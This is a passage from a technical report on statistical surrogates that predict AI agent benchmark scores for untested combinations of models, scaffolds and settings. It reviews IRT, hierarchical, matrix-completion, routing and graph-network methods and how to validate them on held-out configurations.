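PromptEval fits each AI model separately, and its data suggest that a surrogate for several models would need more than one fixed effect per prompt. Within a typical MMLU subject, accuracy differed by about 10 percentage points between the best and worst prompt templates for most of the 15 models tested, but which templates worked well varied from model to model. An additive surrogate would average these effects across models and predict that the prompt makes little difference.

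### Difficulty from the text of a question

PromptEval needs answers to a question to estimate its difficulty. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) predicts difficulty from the question's text instead. The preprint covers 172 models, 22 datasets and 217,268 questions; the published version reports 183 models.

The method feeds each question, with a short description of its dataset, to Llama-3-8B and takes an embedding of 4,096 numbers. A linear formula converts the embedding into a difficulty. The fitting procedure alternates between calculating how probable the recorded answers are, averaged over the abilities the models might have, and adjusting the formula's weights to make those answers more probable. The resulting predictions were about as accurate as those from difficulties estimated separately for each question.

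A new question therefore needs one embedding instead of answers from dozens of models. This amortises evaluation over questions, but not over settings. Truong and colleagues leave three settings to future work: sampling temperature, worked examples in the prompt, and instructions to reason step by step.

They do offer a way to predict a new model's ability, from the logarithm of its training compute, which they collected for 67 models. For models and questions that were both absent from the fit, the AUC was 0.82, compared with 0.84 for those in it. AUC is the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, and 0.5 is chance. Ge and colleagues point out that training compute is unavailable for many models, especially proprietary ones. Training compute also cannot distinguish two scaffolds around the same model, or two releases that differ mainly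 in later training. On AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, four versions of GPT-3.5 had abilities ranging from −0.63 to 0.99. On a question of difficulty zero, the lowest ability gives a 35% chance of a correct response and the highest gives 73%, so a surrogate should treat each version as a separate component.

Giving each model a single ability also hides how its performance differs between kinds of work. The AUC on held-out answers was 0.83 when each model had one ability for all 22 datasets, and 0.87 when it had a separate ability for each dataset.

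### Splitting an agent into model and scaffold

In their main test, Ge and colleagues used the additive formula to predict results for new combinations of model and scaffold. In each of five rounds, they set aside a fifth of the agents, fitted the formula to the rest, and predicted results for the set-aside agents whose model and scaffold both still appeared in the training data. They repeated this with 20 random divisions of the agents. They could not run this test on SWE-bench Pro or GSO because every model on them ran in the same scaffold.

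They also set aside tasks, and then whole benchmarks. For these tests, they predicted each task's difficulty from its embedding and from 15 ratings by language models, such as how much specialist knowledge it requires.

| Held out | Benchmark | Baseline AUC | Predicted AUC | Oracle AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combinations | SWE-bench Verified | 0.852 | 0.930 | 0.949 |
| Combinations | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.839 | 0.923 | 0.935 |
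| Tasks | SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.841 | 0.945 |
| Tasks | SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.918 |
| Tasks | GSO | 0.718 | 0.787 | 0.916 |
| Tasks | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.792 | 0.932 |
| Whole benchmark | SWE-bench Pro | 0.571 | 0.674 | 0.913 |
| Whole benchmark | GSO | 0.637 | 0.719 | 0.912 |

The oracle is a standard IRT model fitted to all the results, including the held-out ones, so it shows roughly the best that IRT could do. The baseline depends on the test. For new combinations, it is the share of other agents that solved each task. For new tasks, it is the agent's average success rate, and for a new benchmark, the model's success rate in any scaffold.

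Predictions for new combinations come within 0.02 of the oracle, while those for new benchmarks fall short by almost 0.2 or more. The company mostly faces the easier case, because it runs the same 500 tasks every time and can estimate their difficulties directly. If it later adds its own tasks, it should give the difficulty predictor more than the problem description. On SWE-bench Verified, ratings based on the description alone reached an AUC of 0.786, compared with 0.845 for ratings also based on the code repository, the tests and the reference solution.

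Ge and colleagues ran two further checks on the split between model and scaffold. In the first, they hid individual results at random, without hiding any agent entirely, and compared the additive formula with standard IRT, which gives every agent its own ability. The additive formula's AUC was at most 0.005 lower on any benchmark. In the second, they estimated model abilities from Terminal-Bench 2.0 runs in one scaffold, Terminus 2. These estimates had a correlation of 0.974 with the model abilities estimated from all scaffolds.

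Both checks are weaker than they look. The 38 models on Terminal-Bench 2.0 appear in 112 combinations, and Ge and colleagues suggest that having only about three scaffolds per model may explain the high correlation. Across all four benchmarks, 46 of the 72 scaffolds appear only once. When a scaffold has run with a single model, its ability can absorb anything the model's ability doesn't explain, including any interaction between the two. The test of new combinations also excludes these scaffolds, because setting aside a scaffold's only agent removes that scaffold from the training data. The test therefore covers the more widely used scaffolds, which may also be the ones that work with many models.

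### Where the accuracy comes from

Most of the AUC for new combinations comes from knowing which tasks are hard. A baseline that uses only task difficulty gives every agent the same prediction for a task, yet its AUC is about four-fifths of the way from chance to the additive formula's on both benchmarks. A baseline that uses only an agent's average score reaches just 0.718 on SWE-bench Verified. Truong and colleagues also found that a large part of the predictive power in their data came from difficulty, which they attribute to having about a thousand times as many questions as models.

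For a single configuration, predicted ability has no effect on AUC. Raising it by 2 raises the predicted chance of success on every task but leaves the tasks in the same order. Truong and colleagues estimated abilities from 50 questions and predicted answers to 50 others with an average AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.50 when a model's average score was used as the prediction. But the average score is the same for every question, so it could not have ranked one model's answers better than chance.

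A company choosing between configurations already knows that some tasks are harder for all its agents. It needs to know which agent will solve more tasks. The rise from 0.852 to 0.930 shows that the additive formula contains such information. It is unclear how much of this information concerns scaffolds, because the test of new combinations includes no predictor that is given the model's identity but not the scaffold's.

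Ge and colleagues also tried other ways of combining the two abilities on SWE-bench Verified:

| Rule for combining model and scaffold ability | AUC |
|---|---|
| Sum | 0.939 |
| Sum, with each model more or less sensitive to scaffolds | 0.939 |
| Larger of the two | 0.937 |
| Smaller of the two | 0.937 |
| Product | 0.933 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.815 |

These rules have very different practical consequences. Raising a scaffold's ability from 0.5 to 1.5 helps every model under the sum, but does nothing for a model with an ability of 2.0 if only the larger ability counts. An AUC difference of 0.002 gives an evaluator little reason to prefer one rule over the other, particularly because the comparison held out individual results rather than whole combinations. The sum is convenient and fits well, but these results do not establish that models and scaffolds combine that way.

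Ge and colleagues warn that the additive pattern may break down as developers train more models together with specialised scaffolds. A model trained in its own developer's scaffold might lose more than others when it moves elsewhere, and neither fixed ability can represent that loss. (Experiments that run every model in every scaffold can measure such losses, and surrogates with learned interaction terms try to predict them.)

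### How many tasks a prediction replaces

Adaptive testing gives a more useful measure of the additive formula's accuracy. After each result, the evaluator updates the estimate of the agent's ability and chooses the task that will provide the most information about it. A task's information is P × (1 − P), where P is the predicted chance of success. It peaks at 0.25 when P is 50% and falls to 0.09 when P is 90%, because the agent will then probably succeed whether its ability is slightly above or below the estimate.

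Ge and colleagues set aside 30 model-scaffold pairs on SWE-bench Verified whose components appeared in other agents. Their method starts from the sum of the model's ability and the scaffold's ability, then chooses tasks adaptively. They compared it with adaptive and random task selection, both starting from a vague guess. They measured error as the absolute difference between the current estimate and the ability estimated from the full benchmark.

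Before any direct test of the agent, the additive prediction had an average error of 0.79 log-odds. Random selection needed about ten tasks to reach the same accuracy. By about 40 tasks, all three methods performed similarly, because the agent's own results outweighed the starting guess.

The average error of 0.79 log-odds turns a 50% chance of success into 69% or 31%. The effect on a whole benchmark score is smaller because many tasks are so easy or hard that the error barely changes the chance. If task difficulties follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.5, an agent that should score 50% would be predicted to score about 60%. That is close to the 11 points by which Epoch AI found that scaffolds can change GPT-5's score, so the typical error could hide the effect the company wants to measure. If the errors also follow a bell curve, one prediction in twenty would be off by more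 than about 1.9 log-odds, enough to turn 50% into 87%.

At $0.80 per attempt, running ten tasks on each of the company's 11,320 untested configurations would cost about $90,600, slightly more than the $80,000 for 200 full training runs. This comparison somewhat favours direct testing because it leaves out setup costs and assumes that the company already knows how difficult the tasks are. A balanced design might also predict better than leaderboard data in which most scaffolds appear once. But the company's configurations also differ in prompts, tools and budgets, each of which adds error.

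Forty tasks cost $32, compared with $400 for a full run. If the evaluator can always find a task that the agent has about a 50% chance of solving, those forty tasks alone reduce the standard error to about 0.32 log-odds. This approach assumes that tasks have the same order of difficulty for the new agent as for earlier ones. A scaffold with an unusually good search tool might solve hard tasks in large repositories and fail easy ones elsewhere, so a short adaptive test could give a misleading result. The experiment does not fully test this assumption, because Ge and colleagues compared each estimate with another IRT ability estimate rather than with the agent's actual score.

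Truong and colleagues report that adaptive testing needed 53% fewer questions than random testing on average, and up to 86% fewer, to reach a high standard of reliability. They used 200 simulated test-takers, so these savings also depend on real models behaving as the formula predicts. The number of available questions matters too. With a pool of 5,236 AIR-Bench questions, the method reached the target after 31, but with a much smaller pool, 31 questions were not enough. SWE-bench Verified has only 500 tasks, and a very strong or very weak agent may have close to a 50% chance of solving only a few of them.

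### Pulling sparse results towards the average

Ge and colleagues observed that scaffolds appearing only once tend to get high ability estimates if they were paired with a strong model. Hierarchical statistical models reduce this kind of error by treating the configurations as members of a group and estimating how much the members usually differ. They pull results based on few attempts towards the group's average.

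Suppose the company's configurations average 60%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and one of them solves 16 of 20 tasks. Its raw score is 80%, but luck could easily account for much of the difference. A simple hierarchical estimate gives the raw score a weight of

w = τ² / (τ² + s²),

where τ² is the variance between configurations and s² is the variance due to chance. Here τ² is 0.01 and s² is about 0.24 / 20 = 0.012, so w is 0.45 and the estimate is 69%. If the configuration had solved 400 of 500 tasks, w would be 0.95 and the estimate would be 79%.

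*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework and software for such analyses from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. It contrasts hierarchical models with "flat" ones, which estimate each group separately and tend to exaggerate differences. The framework is meant to work with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation, while the paper's rule of thumb for conventional tests is 20 to 30 per group. The framework can include prompts, model families and agent scaffolds as separate sources of variation. But the analyst must choose prior distributions and check that the fitting process has settled on a stable answer, which Luettgau and colleagues rate as the most demanding part.

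For a surrogate, the additive prediction is a better centre than the overall average. The evaluator can add a term γ for each combination:

P = σ(θ_model + θ_scaffold + γ_combination − β_task).

The γ terms follow a bell curve around zero, with a standard deviation that the program estimates from the combinations already tested. For model B in scaffold Y, the additive model predicted 82% and a direct test gave 70%. If γ has a standard deviation of 0.5, the hierarchical estimate is about 74% if the test covered 50 tasks and close to 70% if it covered 500.

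For an untested combination, γ is zero on average, so the prediction remains 82%. But the interaction in any one combination may not be zero, so the 95% range runs from 63% to 92% even if the evaluator knows the abilities exactly. An additive model without γ would give a far narrower range, because each ability is estimated from thousands of attempts. To estimate the spread of γ, the evaluator needs scaffolds that have been run with several models, and most scaffolds in Ge and colleagues' data have not been.

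The pull towards the centre also means that, if B really does work badly in Y, the estimate after a short test will understate the problem.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has recommended a similar approach for benchmark results. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) uses mixed models, which include hierarchical models of this kind. According to NIST's *New Report*, the study analysed 22 language models on three question-answering benchmarks. The mixed models gave estimates similar to ordinary averages but with narrower uncertainty ranges, provided that their additional assumptions held. The study compared models but not scaffolds, so its results support the statistical method but do not show how well it predicts new configurations.

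NIST also distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the broader range of similar questions. Two models can differ clearly on the benchmark but not on the broader range, because another selection of questions might reverse their order. If the company wants to know which configuration will fix more of its own bugs, it needs to estimate accuracy on the broader range, and its surrogate should give wider uncertainty ranges.

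The same analysis can separate differences between questions from inconsistency on a single question. A group of models scored about 83% on both a set of questions about tables and a set about logical arguments. On the tables, they tended to get the same questions right or wrong every time, while on the arguments their answers to a single question varied more between attempts. A surrogate given each question's difficulty can predict individual results well on the tables, but on the arguments it can estimate the success rate while each result still depends partly on chance. Agents are also inconsistent. When Ge and colleagues counted every attempt on Terminal-Bench 2.0 separately, instead of the majority result for each task, even the oracle's AUC fell by about 0.02.

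## Learning a shared encoding of settings

If the company adds a seventh tool, the additive model's encoding gains a column, but the 200 direct tests contain no information about the new column's coefficient.

Numerical settings are easier to encode than tools or prompts. A surrogate with results at 1 million and 4 million tokens can estimate the score at 2 million, because 2 million lies between them. Tools such as a shell, a browser and a database client have no such order. When each tool has its own column, all tools are equally far apart, so the encoding does not show that two web search tools have more in common than a search tool and a calculator. Labels for prompts have the same problem, because a prompt with one corrected comma gets a new label, just as a complete rewrite does.

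A shared encoding represents each component as a vector (a list of numbers), with the aim that components with similar effects are close together. Results for one component can then improve predictions for those near it. Researchers have derived such vectors from past results, text and the structure of an agent's workflow.

| Encoding | What the evaluator needs | What the surrogate can predict |
|---|---|---|
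| Labels | Results for every component | New combinations, if effects add up |
| Vectors learned from results | Results for every component, across many tasks or partners | New combinations, including some interactions, and a new component after a few runs |
| Text descriptions | A description of each component, and results for many described components | Possibly a new component before its first run |
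| Workflow graphs | The agents in each workflow, their prompts and their connections, and results for many workflows | Possibly a new arrangement of agents |

Text descriptions are the most promising option, but they need varied training data. The company's 200 tests include only four scaffolds, so a surrogate has only four examples for learning how a scaffold's description relates to its performance, no matter how many tasks each scaffold attempted. Similar wording also doesn't guarantee a similar effect. "Run the tests before you finish" and "Do not run the tests before you finish" differ by only two words, but they could have opposite effects on a coding agent.

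### Completing a table

Matrix completion is the simplest way to learn vectors from results. Suppose an evaluator runs three configurations on three benchmarks and records how many points each configuration scores above or below the benchmark's usual average, but one result is missing.

| | Coding | Maths | Web research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration A | +8 | +4 | +12 |
| Configuration B | −4 | −2 | −6 |
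| Configuration C | +6 | +3 | ? |

C's two known results are three-quarters of A's, so a reasonable estimate for the missing one is +9. We get the same answer if we give each configuration a strength (2, −1 and 1.5) and each benchmark a sensitivity (4, 2 and 6), then multiply the two. A table has rank 1 if every entry is the product of one number for its row and one for its column. An additive model cannot reproduce this table because it would need A to lead B by the same amount on every benchmark, and the actual leads are 12, 6 and 18 points.

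In a table of rank 2, each row and each column has two numbers. The prediction for a cell is the product of the row's and column's first numbers plus the product of their second numbers. The first number might represent general ability and the second a leaning towards coding over maths. Real scores don't fit exactly, so the fitting program minimises the squared errors on the known cells plus a penalty for large numbers.

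Like the additive model, the method needs some results in every row.

### BenchPress

Published benchmark scores form a large table with many gaps. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) collected scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks from developers' announcements, technical reports and public leaderboards. The resulting table has 2,604 of the 11,172 possible scores, or 23.3%.

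Their predictor, BenchPress, converts percentages to log-odds, puts all the benchmarks on a common scale, and predicts each missing score as

overall average + model offset + benchmark offset + rank-2 term.

The first three terms form an additive model. The rank-2 term represents how some models do better on some benchmarks than the additive part predicts. The whole formula contains about 650 numbers.

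Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose rank 2 because it gave the lowest error on hidden scores. Two factors also explained more than 90% of the variance in each block they examined that had no gaps. This evidence is weaker because the blocks are small. One contains six models and 13 benchmarks, so after subtracting the benchmark averages, five factors would explain all of its variance. Across the completed table, the first factor follows general capability, with GPT-5.5 at one end and Llama 3.2 1B at the other. The second separates coding and long-document benchmarks from competition maths and agentic search.

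In the main test, half of each model's scores were hidden and then predicted with a median error of 4.6 points. When two models' true scores on a benchmark differed by at least five points, the predictions ranked them correctly 92.1% of the time. Errors were smaller for models that had many known scores and a closely similar model in the table.

A second test imitated the release of a new model. For each of 27 models, Zeng and Papailiopoulos trained BenchPress only on models released earlier, revealed a few of the new model's scores, and predicted the rest. The median error was 9.20 points with one revealed score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten.

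These errors look smaller than they are because the revealed scores count as predictions with zero error. Suppose a model has 25 published scores. With five revealed, the median of all 25 errors is the eighth smallest of the 20 errors on hidden scores. With ten revealed, it is the third smallest of 15. Some of the improvement from 4.83 to 2.57 points therefore comes from counting more zeros. The test always reveals at least one score, so it does not cover a model that nobody has run.

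For deployment configurations, the larger limitation is that each row in BenchPress is a model in one canonical setting, usually the one its developer emphasises. Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed variants of the same model, such as different levels of reasoning effort, because one variant's scores would make another's too easy to predict. But a company comparing configurations needs those variants. It already knows they will score similarly, and wants to know which is better and by how much.

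The scaffold also varies within a row, since different organisations ran different benchmarks. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that changing the scaffold can move a score by more than five points, which exceeds BenchPress's median error. BenchPress has no column for the scaffold, so it treats such a difference as noise or as a property of the model.

### Rows that include the scaffold

In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a table in which each row is a model in a particular scaffold. They ran eight models on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks, three times each, at a cost of more than $300,000. Every model ran in Terminus-2, a simple scaffold that works with any model, and in its own developer's scaffold (Codex, Claude Code or Gemini CLI). This gives a table of 16 configurations with no gaps.

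Shi and colleagues applied principal component analysis, a method that finds the few directions in which the rows of a table differ most. One shared capability factor explained most of the variation, and including the scaffolds added one further direction. They also looked for redundant benchmarks and selected 12 of the 54. Each of the other 42 had a rank correlation of at least 0.7 with one of those 12. Within a typical benchmark, three well-chosen tasks ranked configurations almost the same way as the full set, with an average correlation of 0.92.

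This is encouraging but indirect evidence for a surrogate. The correlations measure how well one ranking matches another, so they cannot be compared with BenchPress's 4.6-point error on hidden scores. A surrogate could also get most of the ranking right from the models' overall strength alone. In a regression that allowed for differences between benchmarks, the estimated effects of the eight models spanned 45 points, while those of the four scaffolds spanned 9. The models ranged from GPT-5 nano to Claude Opus 4.6, so a company choosing between models of similar strength would see a smaller spread, and the scaffold would matter relatively more.

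The table also has few links between scaffolds. No Claude model ran in Codex and no GPT model ran in Claude Code, so only Terminus-2 connects the three families. The same group also ran nine models, eight of them new to the study, on Harbor-Index, a set of 82 difficult tasks chosen from the 54 benchmarks. GPT-5.5 solved 28.0% of them in Codex and 19.5% in Terminus-2. MiniMax M3 solved 3.7% in Claude Code and 6.1% in Terminus-2, a difference of only two tasks.

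### Vectors for models and scaffolds

A surrogate that has one row per configuration needs a new row for every new combination of model and scaffold. Separate vectors for models and scaffolds avoid this, because the surrogate can represent a new combination of a known model and a known scaffold with the two vectors it already has. *HM-Router* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) builds a surrogate of this kind to choose a model and a scaffold for each task.

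HM-Router first converts the task's text into an embedding with a fixed language model, and shortens it to 32 numbers. It describes each model and each scaffold with 32 numbers as well, calculated from up to three kinds of information:

- An identity vector, which starts without meaning and changes during training to fit the results.
- A summary of past behaviour. For each training task, HM-Router multiplies the task's embedding by a number between −1, if every run with the component failed, and 1, if every run succeeded. It adds up the products and divides by the number of training tasks. The summary also includes the component's average success rate and a count of the pairs in which it has run.
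- For scaffolds only, an embedding of a text description.

Let q, m and s be the vectors for the task, the model and the scaffold. Leaving out a constant and some rescaling, the score of a pair on a task is

Σ (aₖqₖmₖ + bₖqₖsₖ + cₖqₖmₖsₖ),

where the sum runs over the 32 positions, and a, b and c are weights learned in training. The score is the log-odds of success.

The first two products make up the additive part. They allow a model or a scaffold to suit some tasks better than others, but on any one task a scaffold adds the same amount for every model. The third product is the interaction. Suppose that in one position the weight and the task's value are both 1, model A has 2, model B has −2, scaffold X has 0.5 and scaffold Y has −0.5. The interaction then adds 1 to the log-odds for A in X and subtracts 1 for A in Y. The signs are reversed for B, so the interaction favours X for A and Y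 for B. On a task whose value in that position is 0, this effect disappears.

The interaction term has no coefficient specific to a single pair. If model C has succeeded and failed on much the same tasks as A, it has a similar vector, and HM-Router predicts that C also suits scaffold X, even if C has never been run with X. This is the main difference from the hierarchical model that has a γ term for each combination, which averages zero for every untested pair.

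### Results on tested pairs

Chen and colleagues assembled results from 12 public agent benchmarks, covering 73 models and 25 scaffolds. The results include 293 model-scaffold pairs, an average of about 24 per benchmark, with a pair counted once for each benchmark on which it ran. The data contain few links between scaffolds. The SWE-bench Verified data have 23 pairs and three scaffolds, but only two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4, appear in more than one scaffold.

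A separate surrogate was trained for each benchmark on 70% of its tasks and tested on the other 30%. On each test task, HM-Router picks the pair with the highest score. The measure is the share of tasks that the chosen pairs solved, divided by the share that an oracle would solve by picking a successful pair whenever one exists.

| Method | Share of the oracle's successes |
|---|---|
| HM-Router | 73.9% |
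| HM-Router without the interaction term | 68.5% |
| IRT-based router | 66.7% |
| EmbedLLM, one learned vector per pair | 65.5% |
| Random choice | 49.6% |

The interaction term accounts for 5.4 points. Chen and colleagues also compared two models in two scaffolds at a time and checked whether the surrogate predicted which model would gain more from a change of scaffold. Among differences large enough to distinguish from chance, the additive version was right in 56% of cases and the full version in 85%.

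Every pair in these comparisons also had training results on other tasks, so the surrogate only had to generalise from those tasks to new ones. The comparisons show that the three-way term can represent an interaction, but not that it can predict one for a pair that has never been run.

HM-Router also predicts whether a particular run will succeed, with an AUC 0.055 higher than EmbedLLM's. Like the additive model, HM-Router can raise its AUC by distinguishing hard tasks from easy ones, so this gain does not show how accurately it would estimate a configuration's overall score. The main measure doesn't show that either, because it depends only on which pair HM-Router ranks first.

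### Results on withheld pairs

In the test closest to the company's problem, Chen and colleagues withheld all training results for some model-scaffold pairs but still let HM-Router choose those pairs. They withheld results for the pairs with the best training results first. They compared HM-Router with a simple rule that averages the success rates of the model and the scaffold, and with a version of HM-Router that could choose only pairs with training results.

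| Pairs withheld | HM-Router, any pair | Component averages, any pair | HM-Router, tested pairs only | Oracle, tested pairs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.1% | 63.5% | 64.2% | 98.3% |
| 25% | 63.5% | 60.2% | 61.9% | 94.2% |
| 50% | 52.1% | 52.9% | 46.8% | 80.3% |
| 75% | 48.3% | 40.3% | 39.6% | 63.5% |
| 90% | 49.3% | 37.4% | 33.5% | 42.2% |
| All but one | 51.3% | 47.5% | 23.4% | 23.4% |

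The learned vectors beat simple averages by more than three points when a tenth or a quarter of the pairs are withheld, but do slightly worse when half are withheld, even though the averages ignore the task and contain no interaction term. An evaluator with results for only half of the possible pairs might gain nothing from the more complicated surrogate.

Chen and colleagues emphasise the result at 90% withholding, where access to untested pairs raises HM-Router's score by 15.8 points, to 49.3%. But random choice scored 49.6% in their main comparison. Both experiments let methods choose from the full set of pairs and divide scores by the same oracle's score. The comparison is still inexact, because the withholding experiment has no random baseline and Chen and colleagues do not say whether its averages cover the same 12 benchmarks. If the averages do, random choice would have worked about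 as well as HM-Router at 90%, and slightly better at 75%.

Random choice did so well because the best pairs were removed from the training data first. The tested pairs that remained were the worst ones, so almost any choice outside them was an improvement. The 15.8-point gain shows the value of considering untested pairs, but it is weak evidence that HM-Router can identify the good ones. HM-Router's score also rises from 48.3% to 51.3% as the training data shrink from a quarter of the pairs to a single one, which is hard to explain if its choices were based on those results. However, the skewed training data hurt HM-Router less than the component averages, which fell well below the random level.

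At 90%, a typical benchmark has only two or three pairs left, so many models and scaffolds have no results. For these components, HM-Router sets the identity vector and the behaviour summary to zero, leaving only a description for a scaffold and no information about a model. The experiment therefore tests new components as well as new combinations. The company can avoid both problems by planning its sample so that the 200 tests include every component and are not all poor configurations. The rows for 10% and 25% are a better guide to results from a planned sample.

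### New models and scaffolds

Chen and colleagues tested new components separately by removing every result for one pair, model or scaffold, then revealing its results on one to 20 training tasks. HM-Router beat EmbedLLM by 5.0 points after one task and by 6.9 after 20. A few runs can therefore give a new scaffold a useful vector, but the experiment did not include components with no runs.

Another test, closer to that case, applied HM-Router to three benchmarks that were not in its training data: TauBench Airline, CORE-Bench Hard and SciCode. It averaged 49.4%, compared with 32.9% for the IRT-based router and about 29% for random choice. Of the 25 model-scaffold pairs on SciCode, 18 use scaffolds that ran on no other benchmark, so HM-Router had no past results for those scaffolds. But the models in those pairs did have results on other benchmarks, and the average doesn't separate the benefit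 of those results from the benefit of the scaffold's description.

The learned vectors group similar scaffolds together. Chen and colleagues sorted 18 scaffolds into four families: command-line tools, personal assistants, software engineering scaffolds and web agents. For 14 of the 18, the scaffold with the closest vector belonged to the same family, compared with about four expected by chance. HM-Router received the text descriptions but not the family names, and the descriptions alone might produce much of the grouping.

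### Workflows as graphs

Some agents consist of several calls to a language model, each with its own prompt. One call might write a program, a second test it and a third correct it. Such a workflow can naturally be described as a graph, with a node for each call and an arrow wherever one call passes its output to another.

*GNNs as Predictors of Agentic Workflow Performances* (Zhang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) used graph neural networks to predict success from these graphs. The network converts each node's prompt into an embedding. It then updates each node's vector twice, using the vectors of the nodes that send it output, so information travels up to two steps along the arrows. Finally, it combines the node vectors into one, joins that to an embedding of the task, and calculates a probability of success.

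To train and test such networks, Zhang and colleagues released FLORA-Bench, which has about 600,000 results from coding, maths and general reasoning tasks. Before training, they removed tasks that were solved in more than 90% or fewer than 10% of attempts. Two automatic design systems, G-Designer and AFlow, generated the workflows, and GPT-4o-mini ran them. There were six data sets, one for each combination of design system and task type. In each, the networks were trained on a random 80% of the results and tested on 10%. They predicted success or failure correctly 78% of the time on average.

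This random split does not hold out whole workflows or tasks. One of the six data sets contains results for all 453,600 combinations of 189 workflows and 2,400 tasks, so after the split each workflow still has about 1,900 training results and each task about 150. A model with one ability parameter per workflow and one difficulty parameter per task could also make predictions from those results, without using any prompts. The study compared graph networks only with other predictors that take the workflow as input, so the 78% does not show that the graph is necessary.

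In a harder test, the networks were trained on workflows from one design system and tested on workflows from the other. Accuracy fell to between 48% and 68%, where chance is 50%. The networks also failed to transfer between types of task, for example from coding to maths.

*Multi-View Encoders for Performance Prediction in LLM-Based Agentic Workflows* (Trirat, Jeong and Hwang, 2025) tries to improve the encoding with Agentic Predictor, which adds separate vectors for the workflow's complete code and prompt text. On random splits of the same data, its average accuracy was 80.0%, compared with 78.4% for the best graph network and 74.8% for a network that ignores the connections. When trained on AFlow workflows and tested on G-Designer workflows, it reached 62.1%, compared with 59.5% for the best alternative. The richer encoding helped a little with new workflows, but most of the drop in accuracy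 remained.

Adding more views did not always improve accuracy on the random splits either. On the AFlow data, accuracy was 83.5% with the graph alone and 84.4% with all three views. But adding only the prompt text to the graph lowered accuracy to 75.9%, and combining code with text gave lower accuracy than either alone. An evaluator who adds descriptions to an encoding should check each addition on held-out results.

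Even a rough predictor can be useful for searching through workflows. Zhang and colleagues used a graph network's predictions in place of real runs while AFlow improved its designs, which made the search 125 times faster. On a scale from 0 to 1, the resulting workflows scored 0.10 lower on average than those found with real runs, and 0.11 higher than those found with random predictions. The network's predictions therefore gave about half of the benefit of real feedback.

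Neither study encodes the underlying model. Zhang and colleagues ran some of the workflows with four different models, but they trained a separate set of networks for each. The company could not use either predictor to learn how a workflow designed around one model would perform with another.

### Asking a language model

A language model can read a configuration's description without a special encoding. Zeng and Papailiopoulos gave GPT-5.5 the scores of the five models most similar to a target model and asked it to predict the target's score on the same benchmark. They did this once with the real model and benchmark names and once with the names hidden.

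| Predictor | Median error |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with names | 3.50 points |
| GPT-5.5 without names | 4.70 points |
| BenchPress | 4.63 points |

Giving GPT-5.5 the names reduced the error by 1.2 points. The improvement may come from information about what each benchmark measures or from memorised published scores, and the test cannot distinguish between the two. The test also did not hold out new models, because half of each target's scores helped to select its five peers. A company's private scaffold has no published scores to memorise, so the result without names is probably a better guide to how well the method would work there.

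Language models did worse at predicting whether a workflow would succeed on a single task. Trirat and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 five worked examples, and it was right 62.9% of the time, compared with 85.0% for Agentic Predictor. In the FLORA-Bench experiments, DeepSeek V3, which was not trained on the data, was less accurate than the graph networks. A Llama model trained on FLORA-Bench results beat the graph networks on one of the six data sets, but used much more compute per prediction. The results were split at random into training and test sets, so the Llama model had been trained on the same workflows and tasks in other combinations.

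GPT-5.5, GPT-4.1 and the Llama model had some results to work from, either as examples or as training data. Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite Park and colleagues (2025), who tried to predict scores with language models from text descriptions alone. An evaluator with a new tool and no runs would also have only a description to work from. To test a surrogate for that use, the evaluator would have to hold out every result that involves one tool, predict those results from the tool's description, and repeat this for each tool.

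## Checking the surrogate on configurations it has not seen

Hiding every result that involves one tool is a demanding test, and an evaluator does not always need it. The right test depends on what the surrogate will have to predict. The procedure is as follows:

1. List the configurations to predict, and note what is new about them: the combination, a component, the benchmark or the release date.
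2. Hide direct tests that are new in the same way.
3. Fit the surrogate, and a few simple baselines, to the remaining tests.
4. Predict the hidden tests and measure the errors in a way that suits the decision.
5. Repeat with other tests hidden, and report the errors for each model and scaffold as well as the average.

The hidden tests must not influence anything in step 3, including the choice of encoding. If the company tries 20 encodings and keeps the one with the lowest error on the hidden tests, that error will understate the surrogate's error on new configurations. The company should instead choose the encoding by hiding further tests within the training data, which is called nested cross-validation. Ndzomga used this method to choose benchmark tasks, so an agent's own results never affected which tasks were used to predict its score.

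### Hold-out tests from easy to hard

| What the evaluator hides | What the training data still contain | What the test measures |
|---|---|---|
| Random single results | Other results from the same configuration | Filling gaps in a partly tested configuration |
| New combinations | Every component, in other combinations | Predicting an untested mix of known parts |
| New components | No results with that model, scaffold, tool or prompt | Predicting a component before its first run |
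| New benchmarks | Results on other benchmarks | Predicting performance on different work |
| Later releases | Only results from before a chosen date | Predicting next month's agents |

A random split can leak information about the configuration being predicted. Suppose the company has run model B in scaffold Y with three token budgets and wants to check its prediction for the middle one.

| Model | Scaffold | Budget | Score | Random split | New combination |
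|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | X | 2 million | 50% | Training | Training |
| A | Y | 2 million | 60% | Training | Training |
| B | X | 2 million | 75% | Training | Training |
| B | Y | 1 million | 68% | Training | Hidden |
| B | Y | 2 million | 70% | Hidden | Hidden |
| B | Y | 4 million | 72% | Training | Hidden |

In the random split, a surrogate can average the scores for 1 and 4 million tokens and predict 70%, which is correct. With all three B–Y results hidden, the additive model predicts 82%, which is 12 points too high. The random split is a fair test if the company will only ask about new budgets for pairs it has already run, but it is misleading if the company has never run B in Y.

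Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023) measured this effect in *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, using 56,143 results from BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks. Each result was for one combination of model family, model size, task and number of worked examples in the prompt. With a random split, a small neural network explained more than 95% of the variance in scores. It could often predict the result with two worked examples from the results with one and three. When Ye and colleagues hid all results for whole model families on whole tasks, the variance explained fell to 86%. Those families still had results on other tasks, so even this split tested only new combinations of familiar families and tasks.

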